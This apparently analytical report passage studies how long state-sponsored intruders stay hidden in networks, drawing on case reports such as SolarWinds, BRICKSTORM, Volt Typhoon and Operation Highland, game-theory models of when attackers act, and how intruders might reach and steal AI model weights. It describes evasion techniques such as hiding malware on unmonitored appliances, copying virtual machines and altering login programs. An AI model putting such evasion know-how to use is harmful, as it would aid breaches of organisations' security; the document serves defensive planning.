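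Suppose half of all spies are clumsy and stay 92 days on average, while the other half are skilled and stay 393 days on average. The median stay for the whole group is 122 days, the same as Mandiant's median for espionage. Defenders catch about 18 percent of the spies in the first month. By the thirteenth month, about 95 percent of the spies still hidden are skilled, so defenders catch only 8 percent of those remaining that month. After two years, 8 percent of the original group is still hidden, about five times the share if all spies had the same constant chance of discovery and the median stay were still 122 days.

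The spies already present when a pause begins are even harder to find than a group that has just broken in, because 81 percent of these spies are skilled. The table compares the cases, again with illustrative inputs.

| Assumption | Still hidden after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| Constant chance of discovery, 122-day median | 13% | 2% |
| Constant chance of discovery, 393-day average | 40% | 16% |
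| Half clumsy and half skilled, counted from break-in | 21% | 8% |
| Same mixture, spies present when the pause begins | 32% | 13% |
| 393-day average, but detection rate doubles when the pause begins | 16% | 2% |

A developer that applied the 122-day median without adjustment would expect 2 percent of the spies in its network to remain hidden after two years, but the true share might be 13 percent.

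The last row of the table shows the effect of a defender getting better at detection. *Command & Control* (2014), a review of how hackers communicate with their malware, explains why time can help the defender. Unless a company keeps good records, it has to notice a break-in as it happens. But it can notice an intruder's presence on any later day, perhaps with better tools, and a single mistake by the intruder may be enough. In the example with clumsy and skilled spies, the defender would have to raise its detection rate to about two and a half times the starting level within a year to keep the remaining spies from becoming harder to catch. Multiplying the rate does not help find a spy on a device that nobody monitors, because the chance of discovery there is zero.

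Better detection can also temporarily raise the published dwell times. Mandiant released a free BRICKSTORM scanner in September 2025, and a company that used it might discover an intrusion more than a year old. Each such discovery adds a long dwell time to that year's statistics, so the rise in Mandiant's overall median from 11 to 14 days may partly reflect defenders finding spies they would previously have missed.

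## Case reports of state intrusions that lasted years

Investigators who reconstruct a single operation can sometimes tell when the hackers were stealing, preparing or only maintaining access, which can't be learned from a dwell time. Four operations lasted more than a year in at least some victims' networks. Investigators attribute the SolarWinds operation to Russia, and BRICKSTORM, Volt Typhoon and Operation Highland to China or groups linked with it.

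### SolarWinds

SolarWinds, a Texas company, makes Orion, a program that IT departments use to monitor and manage the devices on their networks. Many US federal agencies used it. According to the US Government Accountability Office's audit *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service broke into SolarWinds and hid a backdoor in a genuine Orion update. Customers installed the update themselves and had little reason to be suspicious, since it came from SolarWinds.

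The audit dates the break-in to "as early as January 2019", citing SolarWinds' chief executive. An older summary, GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response (infographic)* (2021), dates the start of the campaign to September 2019. The September date probably marks a later step. According to the Belfer Center's *A review of our current cyber incident response*, which draws on a report by New York's financial regulator, the hackers first got into Orion around September 2019 and tested whether they could add code to it. They inserted the Sunburst backdoor on 20 February 2020, and SolarWinds unknowingly sent it out in updates between March and June. The security company FireEye told SolarWinds about it on 12 December 2020.

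The same operation therefore gives three different dwell times. The hackers were hidden at SolarWinds for about 23 months if they arrived in January 2019, or about 15 months if they arrived in September 2019. A customer that installed a tampered update in March 2020 had the backdoor on its network for about nine months.

Counts of the SolarWinds victims range from nine to 18,000 because they measure different things. SolarWinds estimated that nearly 18,000 customers could have received a tampered update and that the hackers used it to break into fewer than 100 of them, according to Industrial Cyber's *GAO scrutinizes federal responses to SolarWinds, Microsoft Exchange cybersecurity incidents*. The figure of nine, from a National Security Council official, covers only federal agencies. The estimate of fewer than 100 excludes victims the hackers reached by other means, which GAO notes they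 also used.

The hackers followed up on fewer than one in 180 of the customers that might have installed their backdoor. A capable state could therefore have a foothold at a leading AI developer and not use it. A company could have had Sunburst on its servers for most of 2020, which counts as a Russian foothold, without the hackers ever following up.

FireEye, which then owned Mandiant, was one of the victims. Its security staff noticed that someone had registered a second phone to an employee's login, and their investigation led them to Orion. On 13 December, a day after FireEye warned SolarWinds, CISA ordered federal agencies to act. FireEye's discovery had exposed the backdoor at the other victims too. A state that plants the same backdoor in thousands of networks gives thousands of security teams a chance to find it. It avoids that risk by breaking into a single AI developer with tools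 made for that job.

Reuters reported in 2021 that the hackers had obtained information about US counter-intelligence investigations, sanctions on Russians and the response to Covid-19. There may never be a full list of what they took. GAO found that some agencies had preserved much less data than others, which limited the evidence investigators could collect.

### BRICKSTORM

In March 2025, Mandiant began responding to the BRICKSTORM intrusions, a series of break-ins at US law firms, outsourcing companies, software-service providers and other technology firms. The intruders stayed for an average of 393 days. Yoder and colleagues attribute the break-ins to a group they call UNC5221 and to closely related groups, all with suspected links to China. Of the victims in these four cases, the software companies are the most similar to an AI developer.

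The intruders hid on unmonitored machines. Companies usually run a program on their laptops and servers that reports suspicious behaviour to the security team. Many network appliances, such as firewalls and VPN devices, can't run such a program, and companies often don't inventory them or collect their logs. The intruders installed the BRICKSTORM malware on these appliances and disguised it as part of the appliance's own software. They typically worked through one infected appliance and kept two or more others in reserve.

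From there they moved to the software that controls a company's virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share physical hardware. They logged in with valid passwords that their malware had probably captured on the appliances. In at least two cases, they copied the virtual machines that check logins or store passwords, to read the files from the copies. They never switched the copies on, so the security software installed on them never ran. In one log that Yoder and colleagues reproduce, an intruder ordered a copy of a login server at 03:37, had it by 03:42 and deleted it at 04:05. The group mostly did this between 01:00 and 10:00 UTC, which is 9 a.m. to 6 p.m. in Beijing.

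The intruders also logged in to internal code stores with valid accounts and downloaded whole repositories as ZIP files. Mandiant suggests that data from these victims could help the group discover new software flaws. Source code is far smaller than model weights, but like them it is a valuable set of files in a known place, some employees' accounts can read it, and a thief has to copy it only once.

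Mandiant often couldn't establish how the intruders had got in because the early logs were gone. In at least one case, the intruders had used a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about and so hasn't fixed. A victim that never learns the entry point may remove the malware but leave the entry point open. Patching a known flaw also doesn't remove an intruder who has already used it. When hackers working for China's Ministry of State Security exploited flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email servers in early 2021, the backdoors they installed kept working after victims had patched the flaws, according to GAO.

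One copy of the BRICKSTORM backdoor contained a timer. The intruder installed it on an internal server after the victim had started its investigation, and set it not to contact anyone until a date months away. A company that removed every backdoor it could find in June and saw no suspicious traffic in July or August could still have one set to activate in October. For the same reason, an AI developer that searches its network at the start of a pause can't rely on that one search, even if it detects nothing for the next few months.

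Several victims discovered BRICKSTORM by scanning their backups for characteristic pieces of its code. Lists of suspicious internet addresses from earlier cases were much less useful, because Mandiant never saw the group use the same address or the same copy of the malware against two victims. By contrast, after one discovery in the SolarWinds case, every other customer knew exactly what to look for.

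### Volt Typhoon

The Chinese state-sponsored group Volt Typhoon kept access to some American networks for years and seems to have taken little except passwords. The main public account is *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure*, a February 2024 advisory by CISA, the NSA and the FBI based on their work at victims' sites. The agencies confirmed break-ins at several communications, energy, transport and water organisations on the US mainland and in territories including Guam, which has large US military bases. They saw signs that the group had kept access to some of these networks for at least five years.

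The group usually got in through an edge device, such as a router, firewall or VPN appliance at the network's border. It then used tools already on the network and logged in with real administrators' accounts. The hackers studied each victim's staff and systems in advance, and in some cases they may have used stolen accounts only during working hours to avoid setting off an alarm. They also deleted selected log entries. But some victims were small organisations with limited security, and staying hidden for five years in a network that few people monitor takes less skill than in a large technology company's network.

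In most Windows networks, central servers called domain controllers store a database of every account, with the passwords in scrambled form. Volt Typhoon's hackers copied this database and probably worked out the passwords on their own computers. At one victim, they probably extracted it from three domain controllers over four years, and at another they extracted it twice in nine months. The agencies say the hackers did this to get passwords that still worked. Hackers who rely on passwords have to keep stealing new ones, because people change their passwords and leave their jobs. Each new theft gives the defender another chance to notice, although at the first victim there was less than one such chance a year.

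The agencies concluded with high confidence that the group was pre-positioning, which means gaining and keeping access now for use in a later crisis. In their view, neither the choice of victims nor the hackers' behaviour fitted ordinary espionage. A water company has few secrets that would interest an intelligence service for five years, but an enemy might want to stop its pumps and valves in a war. Once the hackers had working accounts, they did little except explore and renew their access, and security companies studying the group had seen the same pattern. The hackers also tried manufacturers' default passwords on computers that run physical equipment. In one confirmed case they reached one control system and could have reached a second. The agencies warned that such access could allow the group to disrupt energy and water supplies or tamper with the cooling of server rooms.

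This reading depends partly on not having seen much theft, which is weaker evidence when the suspects delete logs. At least one victim did lose data, according to *Volt Typhoon Is Still Inside US Infrastructure*, a blog post by the security vendor CybelAngel. In November 2023, the FBI phoned the assistant general manager of the electricity and water department in Littleton, a town near Boston, to say that Chinese hackers had been in the department's systems for nearly ten months. The industrial-security company Dragos then found signs of data theft going back to February. The stolen data was about the utility's operations, which a saboteur would need to know about, so the theft is compatible with pre-positioning.

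Volt Typhoon is good evidence that a state will maintain access for years while hardly using it, but weaker evidence that someone trying to steal model weights would wait as long. An attack on a power grid does most damage at a moment the attacker's government chooses, while a stolen model loses value as rivals catch up. Theorists have modelled how such differences affect the best time to act.

Public exposure did not stop the group. In December 2023, US authorities broke up a network of hacked routers that it used to disguise where its traffic came from. *Volt Typhoon targeted enterprise control planes via ever-changing "Silent Train" relay network* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the group had already begun building another. Researchers at the telecoms company Lumen, who named the new network Silent Train, found that the group had used it to attack systems from which administrators manage whole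 networks. The attacks relied partly on zero-days. An intruder who controls one of these systems doesn't have to move from machine to machine in search of the right account, which is slow and tends to leave traces. In several cases, the hackers also erased or altered the logs.

In *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown*, DiMolfetta (2026) reports that the same research traced a three-year operation against government, defence and infrastructure networks. Sources told DiMolfetta that the operation had also affected Energy Department facilities and utilities. The hackers may have spent much less than three years in any one network. For an AI developer, the attacks on management systems are more worrying than the operation's length, because if an intruder can get from entry to broad control in one step, even a short pause gives them enough time to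 do it.

### Operation Highland

Operation Highland is the longest of the four cases, and the public evidence for it comes only from the security firm Sygnia. In June 2026 Sygnia published an account of a break-in at a large organisation, with the earliest traces dating from 2016 (Mitchell, 2026, *Sygnia uncovers Velvet Ant breach dating back to 2016*). Sygnia attributes the break-in to Velvet Ant, a group it links to China.

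The hackers were inside a part of the organisation's network that news reports described as isolated. Toulas (2026), in *Chinese hackers hijack auth flow, spy on isolated network for a decade*, also calls it "air-gapped", in quotation marks, but it had no real air gap. A network with a real air gap has no connection to any other network, so people have to carry data in and out on a drive. This one had no direct connection to the internet, but it was connected to the organisation's other servers, some of which could be reached from the internet.

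Velvet Ant came in through those servers. Mitchell quotes Chen Tiktin, who leads an incident-response team at Sygnia, as saying the attacker had "no direct path into" the isolated network. The hackers first broke into a public web server and changed its settings so that it passed specially written requests to a second server behind it. A program on the second server then connected to machines in the isolated network and ran the hackers' commands there.

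The case shows that a long-term intruder can get around a barrier made of network settings and intermediate servers. It provides no evidence about files on a machine with no network connection. An AI developer can store an archived model on such a machine, but a model that customers use has to run on a machine with some outside connection.

Inside the isolated network, the hackers replaced the programs that check login passwords on Linux machines. Staff could still log in as usual, but some of the altered programs also accepted a secret password known only to the hackers, and others recorded the names and passwords of everyone who logged in. The hackers also altered the tool that administrators use to work on remote machines, so that it saved every command they typed. Sygnia found nine versions of one altered component, each built in a different environment, and inferred that the group had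 plenty of resources. Because the hackers had altered programs that every Linux machine has, a scanner looking for unfamiliar malware had little to find.

The hackers took passwords, records of administrators' work and unspecified "sensitive data", as Mitchell calls it. Tiktin wrote of a "near-decade of undetected presence", and one log of recorded keystrokes went back more than five years. The oldest traces show that someone was inside in 2016, but the intrusion may have started earlier, and the traces don't show that the hackers were active in every year since.

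Sygnia's incident responders found the traces from 2016 when they began to reconstruct the intrusion, but press accounts don't make clear what first made the organisation suspicious. To remove the hackers, the defenders had to replace the login programs before resetting passwords, because the compromised programs would have passed the new passwords to the intruder (The Hacker News, 2026). This was risky, since a faulty replacement could have locked the administrators out of systems in daily use. Most of the machines had no internet connection, so they couldn't download clean copies. They also ran several versions of Linux, each of which needed matching replacements. Sygnia built a laboratory to rehearse the work before touching the live machines.

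Velvet Ant has a history of surviving clean-ups. In 2024, Sygnia described an earlier campaign in which the group used F5 BIG-IP appliances, which distribute traffic among servers, to stay undetected for three years. According to The Hacker News, each time defenders find one of the group's footholds, it moves to equipment that they watch less closely.

### Time spent hiding, stealing and waiting

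The table shows what investigators have established about each intrusion. SolarWinds has two rows because the hackers used the company mainly to reach its customers.

| Case | Time hidden | Stealing | Waiting or preparing | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds, the company | 15 to 23 months | Mainly tampering with its software | About 5 months from test to real backdoor | Warning from FireEye |
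| SolarWinds' customers | About 9 months from the first updates | Government information; duration unknown | Hackers never followed up on most of the backdoors | FireEye investigated its own break-in |
| BRICKSTORM | 393 days on average | Source code, email and passwords; one login server copied and deleted within 28 minutes | One backdoor with a timer set for months ahead | Mandiant's investigations and victims' scans of backups |
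| Volt Typhoon | At least 5 years at some victims | Password databases, two or three times at two victims; operational data at one utility | Most of the stay | Investigations by US agencies and security firms; an FBI call to Littleton |
| Operation Highland | Close to 10 years | Passwords and commands for more than 5 years; other sensitive data | None documented | Sygnia's investigation; first alarm unclear |

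Investigators have given details of individual thefts in two cases, and in both, stealing took up a tiny part of the stay. The 28 minutes in the BRICKSTORM log are about 1/20,000 of 393 days. The log comes from a single victim, and the same intruder may have stolen many other things there, so the true share was probably higher. If each of Volt Typhoon's three password thefts at one victim had taken a full day, together they would have filled only 0.2 percent of the four years. But in Operation Highland, the hackers could collect something whenever an administrator logged in, and the theft may have lasted nearly as long as the stay.

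The hackers had different reasons to stay. Velvet Ant had a steady supply of new passwords and commands. Volt Typhoon was probably keeping its access for a crisis. The BRICKSTORM intruders could read new email and use the software companies to reach their customers. None of these reasons applies to a thief who has already copied a finished model.

The time a hacker needs to get from a foothold to the target matters more for a pause than the total stay, and only the SolarWinds case has public dates for both events. If the hackers entered in January 2019, they took about eight months to start testing changes to Orion and about 13 to insert the real backdoor. Of the four cases, this is the best example of hackers using time to turn a foothold into something more valuable, which the argument about long pauses requires. At that pace, they could have inserted the backdoor during a developer's two-year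 pause but not during a six-week one. But nobody outside Russian intelligence knows whether they needed all 13 months. They may have been busy with other victims for part of that time, or simply in no hurry.

The other cases are inconclusive. The date of entry is missing for many BRICKSTORM victims. The 2016 traces in Operation Highland come from inside the isolated network, so they don't show how long Velvet Ant had already been on the outer servers. Volt Typhoon's hackers may have been able to do damage long before anyone found them.

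These cases also suggest that catching a patient intruder takes a warning from outside or staff who investigate closely. SolarWinds learned of its intrusion from another company, and Littleton learned from the FBI. Some BRICKSTORM victims found the malware in their backups by threat hunting, which means searching for intruders without waiting for an alarm. FireEye, a security company, caught the hackers through its own monitoring when its staff questioned a second phone on an employee's account. An AI developer with a large security team could hope to do as well, but one that relied on alarms from ordinary security software would have had little chance of detecting BRICKSTORM or the altered login programs in Operation Highland.

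### How common such long stays are

Sygnia reported in March 2025 that a China-linked group it calls Weaver Ant had kept access to a major Asian telecoms company for more than four years, according to Securitricks' *Weaver Ant, the Web Shell Whisperer* (2025). The group adapted and persisted when defenders tried to remove it. *Chinese APT uses SS7, Diameter attacks to spy on targets* (Cimpanu, November 2026) describes a newly discovered Chinese group, SilentAir, that breaks into Asian phone companies. It spies on selected people by abusing the systems that phone networks use to exchange calls and customer data. SilentAir has been active since early 2025, but its stay at any one company may have been shorter.

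A longer list of cases would still not show what share of intrusions stay hidden for years. Suppose states carry out 1,000 break-ins a year and 1 percent stay hidden for five years. That produces ten five-year intrusions a year, the same number as if states carried out 100 break-ins and 10 percent stayed hidden that long. A reader of case reports couldn't tell these two situations apart, but a new intrusion would be ten times as likely to last five years in the second.

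Published cases also overrepresent long intrusions. Security firms get more attention for reporting a ten-year intrusion than a ten-day one, and they have more to say about it. Victims that stop a state-sponsored group at the firewall rarely publish a report. Mandiant's data leaves out undetected spies too, but it is a better guide to how often long stays occur. Stays like these four are much longer than its 122-day median for espionage, but about one in 17 of its 2025 investigations involved a stay of more than a year.

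The case reports establish that some states can keep access for years, and that official warnings don't necessarily make them give up. There is less evidence that they can keep it for years in well-guarded networks. The federal agencies that installed the tampered Orion updates had the backdoor for months rather than years. Some of Volt Typhoon's victims were small and poorly defended, and the advisory doesn't link the five-year stays to the better-defended ones. The BRICKSTORM intruders stayed for more than a year on average at companies that included technology firms, but they did so through appliances that the companies' normal monitoring didn't cover. Operation Highland is the only case in which intruders stayed for many years in a network that its owner had deliberately cut off from the internet, but the owner had left a path through its web servers.

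## Formal models of when a hidden attacker acts

A hacker with hidden access has to decide when to use it. Using it may expose it, but waiting is also risky, because a routine update could close the security hole before the hacker has gained anything. According to *A matter of time*, an essay on how quickly cyberweapons stop working, the strategist Martin Libicki thought attackers should save these weapons for when they need them most, while Andrew Krepinevich thought the fear of losing them would push attackers to strike early. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, built a simple model in which either view can be right.

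### The value of waiting

The model is about a "resource", meaning any way of exploiting a particular weakness in a target's systems, such as a zero-day or an insider. Each year, the owner of the resource sees how much is at stake and decides whether to use it. The owner doesn't know the stakes in later years, only how likely each level is. The model has four main quantities:

- **Stealth (S)** is the chance that the resource still works next year if the owner uses it now.
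- **Persistence (P)** is the chance that it still works next year if the owner leaves it unused. This is narrower than the word's usual meaning in security.
- **The discount factor (w)** is what a gain of 1 next year is worth today.
- **The threshold (T)** is the lowest level of stakes at which the owner uses the resource.

Let *p* be the chance that the stakes reach the threshold in a given year, and *g* the average gain when they do. The value of the resource, V, counts this year's expected gain and all later ones:

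V = p(g + wSV) + (1 − p)wPV

The term with *g* covers years in which the owner acts, and the last term covers years in which the owner waits. Solving for V gives:

V = pg / [1 − pwS − (1 − p)wP]

The best threshold maximizes V. Suppose the roll of a fair die sets the stakes each year, w is 0.95 and S is 0.3. An owner who acts on a 4 or more has *p* = 1/2 and *g* = 5. If P is 0.95, V is 2.5/0.406, or about 6.15. The table gives the value of each policy for a durable resource and a fragile one.

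| Use the resource on | Value if P = 0.95 | Value if P = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Any roll | 4.90 | 4.90 |
| 2 or more | 5.45 | 4.88 |
| 3 or more | 5.89 | 4.60 |
| 4 or more | 6.15 | 4.03 |
| 5 or more | 6.04 | 3.12 |
| 6 only | 4.99 | 1.80 |

The owner of the durable resource should wait for a 4, while the owner of the fragile one should act at once, although that owner would lose almost nothing by passing up a 1. If both waited for a 4, the durable resource would have about a 5 percent chance of failing before its owner used it, and the fragile one would have a 33 percent chance.

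Using the resource cuts its chance of surviving the year from P to S, so each use reduces expected future value by w(P − S)V. The owner should act when the stakes exceed that loss. For the durable resource the loss is about 3.8, so the owner should act on a roll of 4 but not a 3. For the fragile one it is 0.93, so the owner should act on any roll. The owner should therefore wait for higher stakes when its access is more durable. High stealth favours acting early, because a use that nobody notices sacrifices little future value.

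Waiting is more worthwhile when a few events matter far more than the rest. If the six faces of the die are worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the owner of the durable resource should wait for the 32, and even the owner of the fragile one should pass up the 1 and the 2. A group preparing for a war, as Volt Typhoon probably was, faces stakes of this kind. When the stakes are constant, as they are for criminals with stolen card numbers, Axelrod and Iliev advise using the resource as soon and for as long as possible. A thief who wants a finished AI model is closer to the criminals. Whether or not the developer has paused, the thief has little reason to wait unless a better model is coming.

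### How long access lasts

The advice depends heavily on P, and estimates of P differ widely. Herr and Ablon (2017), in *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, presented findings from the research organisation RAND that a zero-day lasts 6.9 years on average and that someone else finds it at a rate of 5.7 percent a year. If the chance of losing it is the same every year, an average life of 6.9 years makes P about 0.87. In the ordinary die example, the owner should then set the threshold at 3 or 4, which are about equally good. But Brown, of the exploit seller Exodus, put the average life closer to one year, according to Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*. An average life of one year makes P about 0.37, and the owner should then act at once.

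Exploit lifespans also vary widely around the average. About a quarter of exploits last no more than 18 months and another quarter last more than nine and a half years, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Risks of Managing a Purchased Cyber Arsenal*. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* cautions that RAND's sample was small and possibly unusual. RAND also measured how often flaws became public, which may differ from how often rival intelligence agencies found them in secret.

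A foothold seems to be more fragile than an unused zero-day. With a constant chance of discovery, Mandiant's figures imply that only about 13 to 40 percent of spies are still hidden after a year. Treating those shares as P, the owner should act at once or, at most, pass up a 1. (Most of these spies were using their access, so the shares probably understate how long an idle foothold would last.)

But this assumes that the stakes change only once a year. If they change every month, a spy with an average stay of 393 days has a monthly P of about 0.93. With S still at 0.3, the spy should wait for a 4 or higher, which takes two rolls on average. In the model, how high a roll the spy should wait for therefore depends on how many rolls the access is likely to outlast, and even a patient spy may wait only a couple of months.

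### Four cases

Axelrod and Iliev applied their model to four cases, including Stuxnet, a computer worm that temporarily disabled about 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. They judged its persistence to be low because it relied on four zero-days. It was stealthy, avoiding detection for 17 months, and the stakes were high because a delay was worth most before Iran could build a nuclear weapon. In the model, the best policy is to use such a resource quickly, and the attackers apparently did.

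Iran's later attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco spread to 30,000 workstations. Aramco noticed it promptly and finished cleaning up within four days. Such low stealth would normally be a reason to wait, but Axelrod and Iliev argue that Iran's leaders wanted to show quickly that they were not passive. Mistakes in the attack's code also suggest haste.

China's everyday industrial espionage is harder to explain, because the hackers used their access when the stakes were not especially high. Axelrod and Iliev suggest that the hackers expected to lose access soon anyway, or expected some victims not to notice for years.

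The last case is about trade rather than hacking. In September 2010, during a dispute over a fishing captain whom Japan had detained, China stopped exporting rare earths, materials used in electronics and cars. China controlled 97 percent of world exports. Japan released the captain within three days, but Japan, the US and others then invested in production outside China. China would probably have kept its hold on the market for years if it had not used it, so the model implies that China should have waited for a more important dispute.

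These cases illustrate the model more than they test it. Axelrod and Iliev judged stealth, persistence and stakes after the events, without putting numbers on them. They had two possible explanations for the espionage, and when the rare-earths case didn't fit, they concluded that China had acted too early. Even Stuxnet's low persistence is debatable. If others discover each of its four zero-days independently at RAND's rate of 5.7 percent a year, there is a 79 percent chance that nobody else finds any of them within a year.

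*A matter of time* proposes a model based on the pricing of American options, which are financial contracts that the holder can exercise at any time before they expire. The value of using a cyberweapon would drift up and down from its current level, and would crash if someone else used the weapon. In Axelrod and Iliev's model, by contrast, each year's stakes are independent of the previous year's. Drifting stakes are more realistic for stolen model weights, since an AI model that leads the field in May will probably still be near the front in June.

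### A game with an active defender

The defender makes no decisions in Axelrod and Iliev's model, but does in FlipIt, a game that van Dijk, Juels and colleagues introduced in a 2013 paper of the same name. An attacker and a defender compete for control of a resource such as a password, a server or a whole network. Either can take control at any time by making a move, but each move has a cost. The attacker's move is a break-in, and the defender's might be a password reset or a clean reinstallation. Neither sees the other's moves, and in the basic game a player can find out who is in control only by moving. A defender may therefore clean a server that nobody has broken into. Each player's score is the share of time they spend in control minus the cost of their moves.

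Suppose a defender reinstalls a server every 30 days and an attacker breaks in every 60 days, with neither knowing the other's timing. The attacker gets in during half of the 30-day intervals and arrives, on average, halfway through. The attacker therefore controls the server for an average of 15 days out of every 60, or 25 percent of the time.

Now suppose that a break-in is worthwhile only if it gives the attacker more than 20 days of control on average. Each break-in gives only 15, so the attacker does better by not attacking. Any reset interval shorter than 40 days has this effect. An attacker who can see the resets and break in again immediately controls the server for the whole interval, so the defender must keep the interval shorter than 20 days to make that attacker give up.

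A defender who can reset the server with little effort therefore has a large advantage. If each reset is as bad for the defender as losing 5 days of control, the game has an equilibrium in which the defender resets every 40 days, the attacker breaks in every 160, and neither gains by changing pace. The attacker then controls the server 12.5 percent of the time, which is just enough to make up for the effort of breaking in.

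In *A Behavioral Investigation of the FlipIt Game*, Nochenson and Grossklags (2013) had 310 people play 20-second rounds against a computer that moved at regular intervals. The players improved with practice, and how much they knew about the computer's strategy affected their results. The experiment tests how people learn the game, but real defenders don't get feedback every 20 seconds. In the original FlipIt paper, van Dijk and colleagues left open many questions about players who adapt during the game. *QFlip* (2019) addresses this problem with a strategy that uses reinforcement learning to decide when to move.

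### Resetting without knowing who is in control

A company that resets a password usually doesn't learn whether anyone had stolen it, but an attacker can detect the reset by trying to log in. Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues conclude in *Defending Against the Unknown Enemy* that the common policy of resetting passwords every 90 days is a poor defence against such an attacker. Someone who knows the schedule can steal the new password right after each reset and control the account nearly all the time. The researchers recommend resetting passwords at random intervals instead.

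In their example, a reset costs $17 and control of an email account is worth $2 a day to either side. If stealing the password costs the attacker $20, random resets every 10 days on average are enough to make the attacker give up. If the theft costs $18, deterrence is too expensive, and the defender does best with resets every 66 days on average. If the theft costs only $4, the best average is 289 days and the attacker keeps most of the account's value. Frequent resets are worthwhile only when they are cheap compared with a break-in. Defenders can make resets cheaper by using virtual machines, since restoring one from a clean copy takes a couple of minutes, far less than reinstalling everything on a physical machine. They can also make break-ins more expensive, for example by splitting a secret across several servers so that an attacker has to control all of them.

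Bowers and colleagues also consider a company with 10,000 keys to its employees' document folders. Stealing all of them costs $10,000 and earns the thief $40,000 a year, so the thief needs three months of undetected access to break even. If the company changes the keys slightly more often than every three months, the theft doesn't pay, even for a thief who can see the changes. This works because employees keep adding and editing documents, so the thief needs continued access to keep profiting.

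Defenders would find it hard to time their resets randomly. *Defending Against Advanced Persistent Threats Using Game-Theory* notes that a security team has to fit its work around the business, while an attacker can act at any hour. FlipIt also assumes that every reset fully restores control and that the players never split control of the resource. In Operation Highland, for example, a simple password reset would not have restored control, because the login programs had been altered.

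### Stolen data cannot be retaken

FlipIt is a poor model of theft. Van Dijk and colleagues write that the game can represent a whole campaign when the attacker wants lasting control, "as opposed to achieving a one-time mission". An attacker who controls a server for one day a month gets a low score, but that day may be enough to copy everything of value.

Resets can still interrupt a slow thief. Suppose a thief needs 10 days inside to find and copy a file, and the defender resets the system every 30 days. A thief who breaks in at a random time has a two-thirds chance of having at least 10 days before the next reset, and so of succeeding. Resets every 9 days would stop the theft if each one removed the thief completely and forced a fresh start. If the thief needs only an hour, the 30-day resets stop about one theft in 720.

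Researchers at the security company RSA developed FlipIt. *FlipThem*, which extends the game to several resources, mentions that RSA was the victim of a targeted attack in 2011. Attackers then tried to use what had been stolen from RSA against the defence company Lockheed Martin. Bowers and colleagues write that rapid discovery stopped the attackers from profiting from the stolen material. A company can replace keys and passwords after they are stolen, but it can't do the same with model weights.

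In *FlipLeakage*, Farhang and Grossklags (2016) changed the game so that the attacker takes over gradually and collects information along the way. A reset can't undo this leak, and it may leave the attacker with part of the earlier access. Suppose a full takeover takes 3.3 months on average. If a reset costs the defender the equivalent of 0.2 months of control, the best interval between resets is about 0.87 months. At a cost of 0.4 months, the best interval is 1.47 months, and at 0.7 the defender does best not to reset at all.

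That last piece of advice does not apply to model weights. In FlipLeakage, a full takeover gives the attacker an immediate reward, but the defender loses only control, and can start regaining it with the next reset. If an attacker copies an AI developer's weights, no later reset reduces the loss, so preventing the first theft is worth far more to the developer than to the defender in FlipLeakage.

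## From a foothold to stolen model weights

A hacker who controls a laptop in an AI developer's office can read its owner's email, but the laptop is unlikely to hold any model weights. To steal the weights, the hacker has to reach a system that stores or runs the model, obtain them in readable form, and move a very large file out of the network before anyone notices. How long this takes depends largely on how fast the developer lets data leave the network.

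### Reaching the weights and reading them

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) considers five settings in which a developer has to protect weights: training, research, use by its own staff, a public service, and computers run by another organisation. A popular model may be in several of these at once, and an intruder needs to steal only the least protected copy. Anthropic's *Risk Report* of February 2026, for example, lists Claude Opus 4.6 as available through Anthropic's own service and the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

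Developers put obstacles between staff computers and the servers that hold weights. One is segmentation, which divides a network into zones with few connections between them, so that control of an office laptop doesn't give access to a computing cluster. The intruders in Operation Highland got past such a division through web servers. Anthropic's report lists ten controls, several of which make a stolen password less useful. Only company-approved devices can log in to systems containing weights, and sensitive systems reject requests from unapproved network locations. Users of the most powerful cloud accounts have to log in again every hour. A second employee has to approve requests for access to the weights, so an intruder who has taken over one engineer's account still has to deceive or compromise a colleague.

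Most employees never need direct access to the weights. A researcher can send a model questions and study the answers without being able to copy its files. RAND recommended that even authorised staff use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, which leaves an intruder with fewer accounts worth stealing.

If the weights are stored encrypted, an intruder who copies the file can't use it without the key. This doesn't protect a running model from someone who controls the server, because the server needs the weights in readable form to compute answers. Confidential computing, which RAND recommended for its second-highest security level, narrows this gap by keeping data encrypted except inside a protected part of the processor. When OpenAI announced extra protection for Astra in August 2026, it particularly emphasized encrypting the weights, according to the technology news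 site SiliconANGLE.

Nobody has published data on how long an intruder would need to get past these obstacles. Waiting can help the intruder, since administrators make mistakes and new software flaws appear, but an intruder might also find a badly protected copy of the weights on the first day.

### RAND's ranking of attackers

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including national security officials and security staff at frontier AI companies, and compiled a list of 38 attack vectors, or ways to get closer to a model's weights. They include exploiting outdated software, bribing an employee, planting a job candidate and breaking in with weapons. The experts rated how feasible each vector would be for five classes of attacker, assuming the victim was an average technology company with only basic security. They judged eight of the 38 feasible only for the two strongest classes, which consist of state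 hackers and groups of similar ability. They disagreed much more about what those two classes can do than about what the weaker ones can do.

RAND then defined five security levels, one for each class.

| Level | Attacks that the system can probably stop | Some protections for weights added at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Access controls and access logs |
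| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers; monitoring of copies |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Restricted software for staff who use the weights; approval by several people |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage; hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | – |

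RAND estimated that the leading states can each run more than 100 standard operations a year, but even they rarely mount a top-priority one. The weights of the world's best model would be an obvious target for such an operation, so SL4 might not be enough to protect them. According to Learn Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, in February 2026 Anthropic cited RAND's view that strong protection against states is "currently not possible" and will require help from national security agencies.

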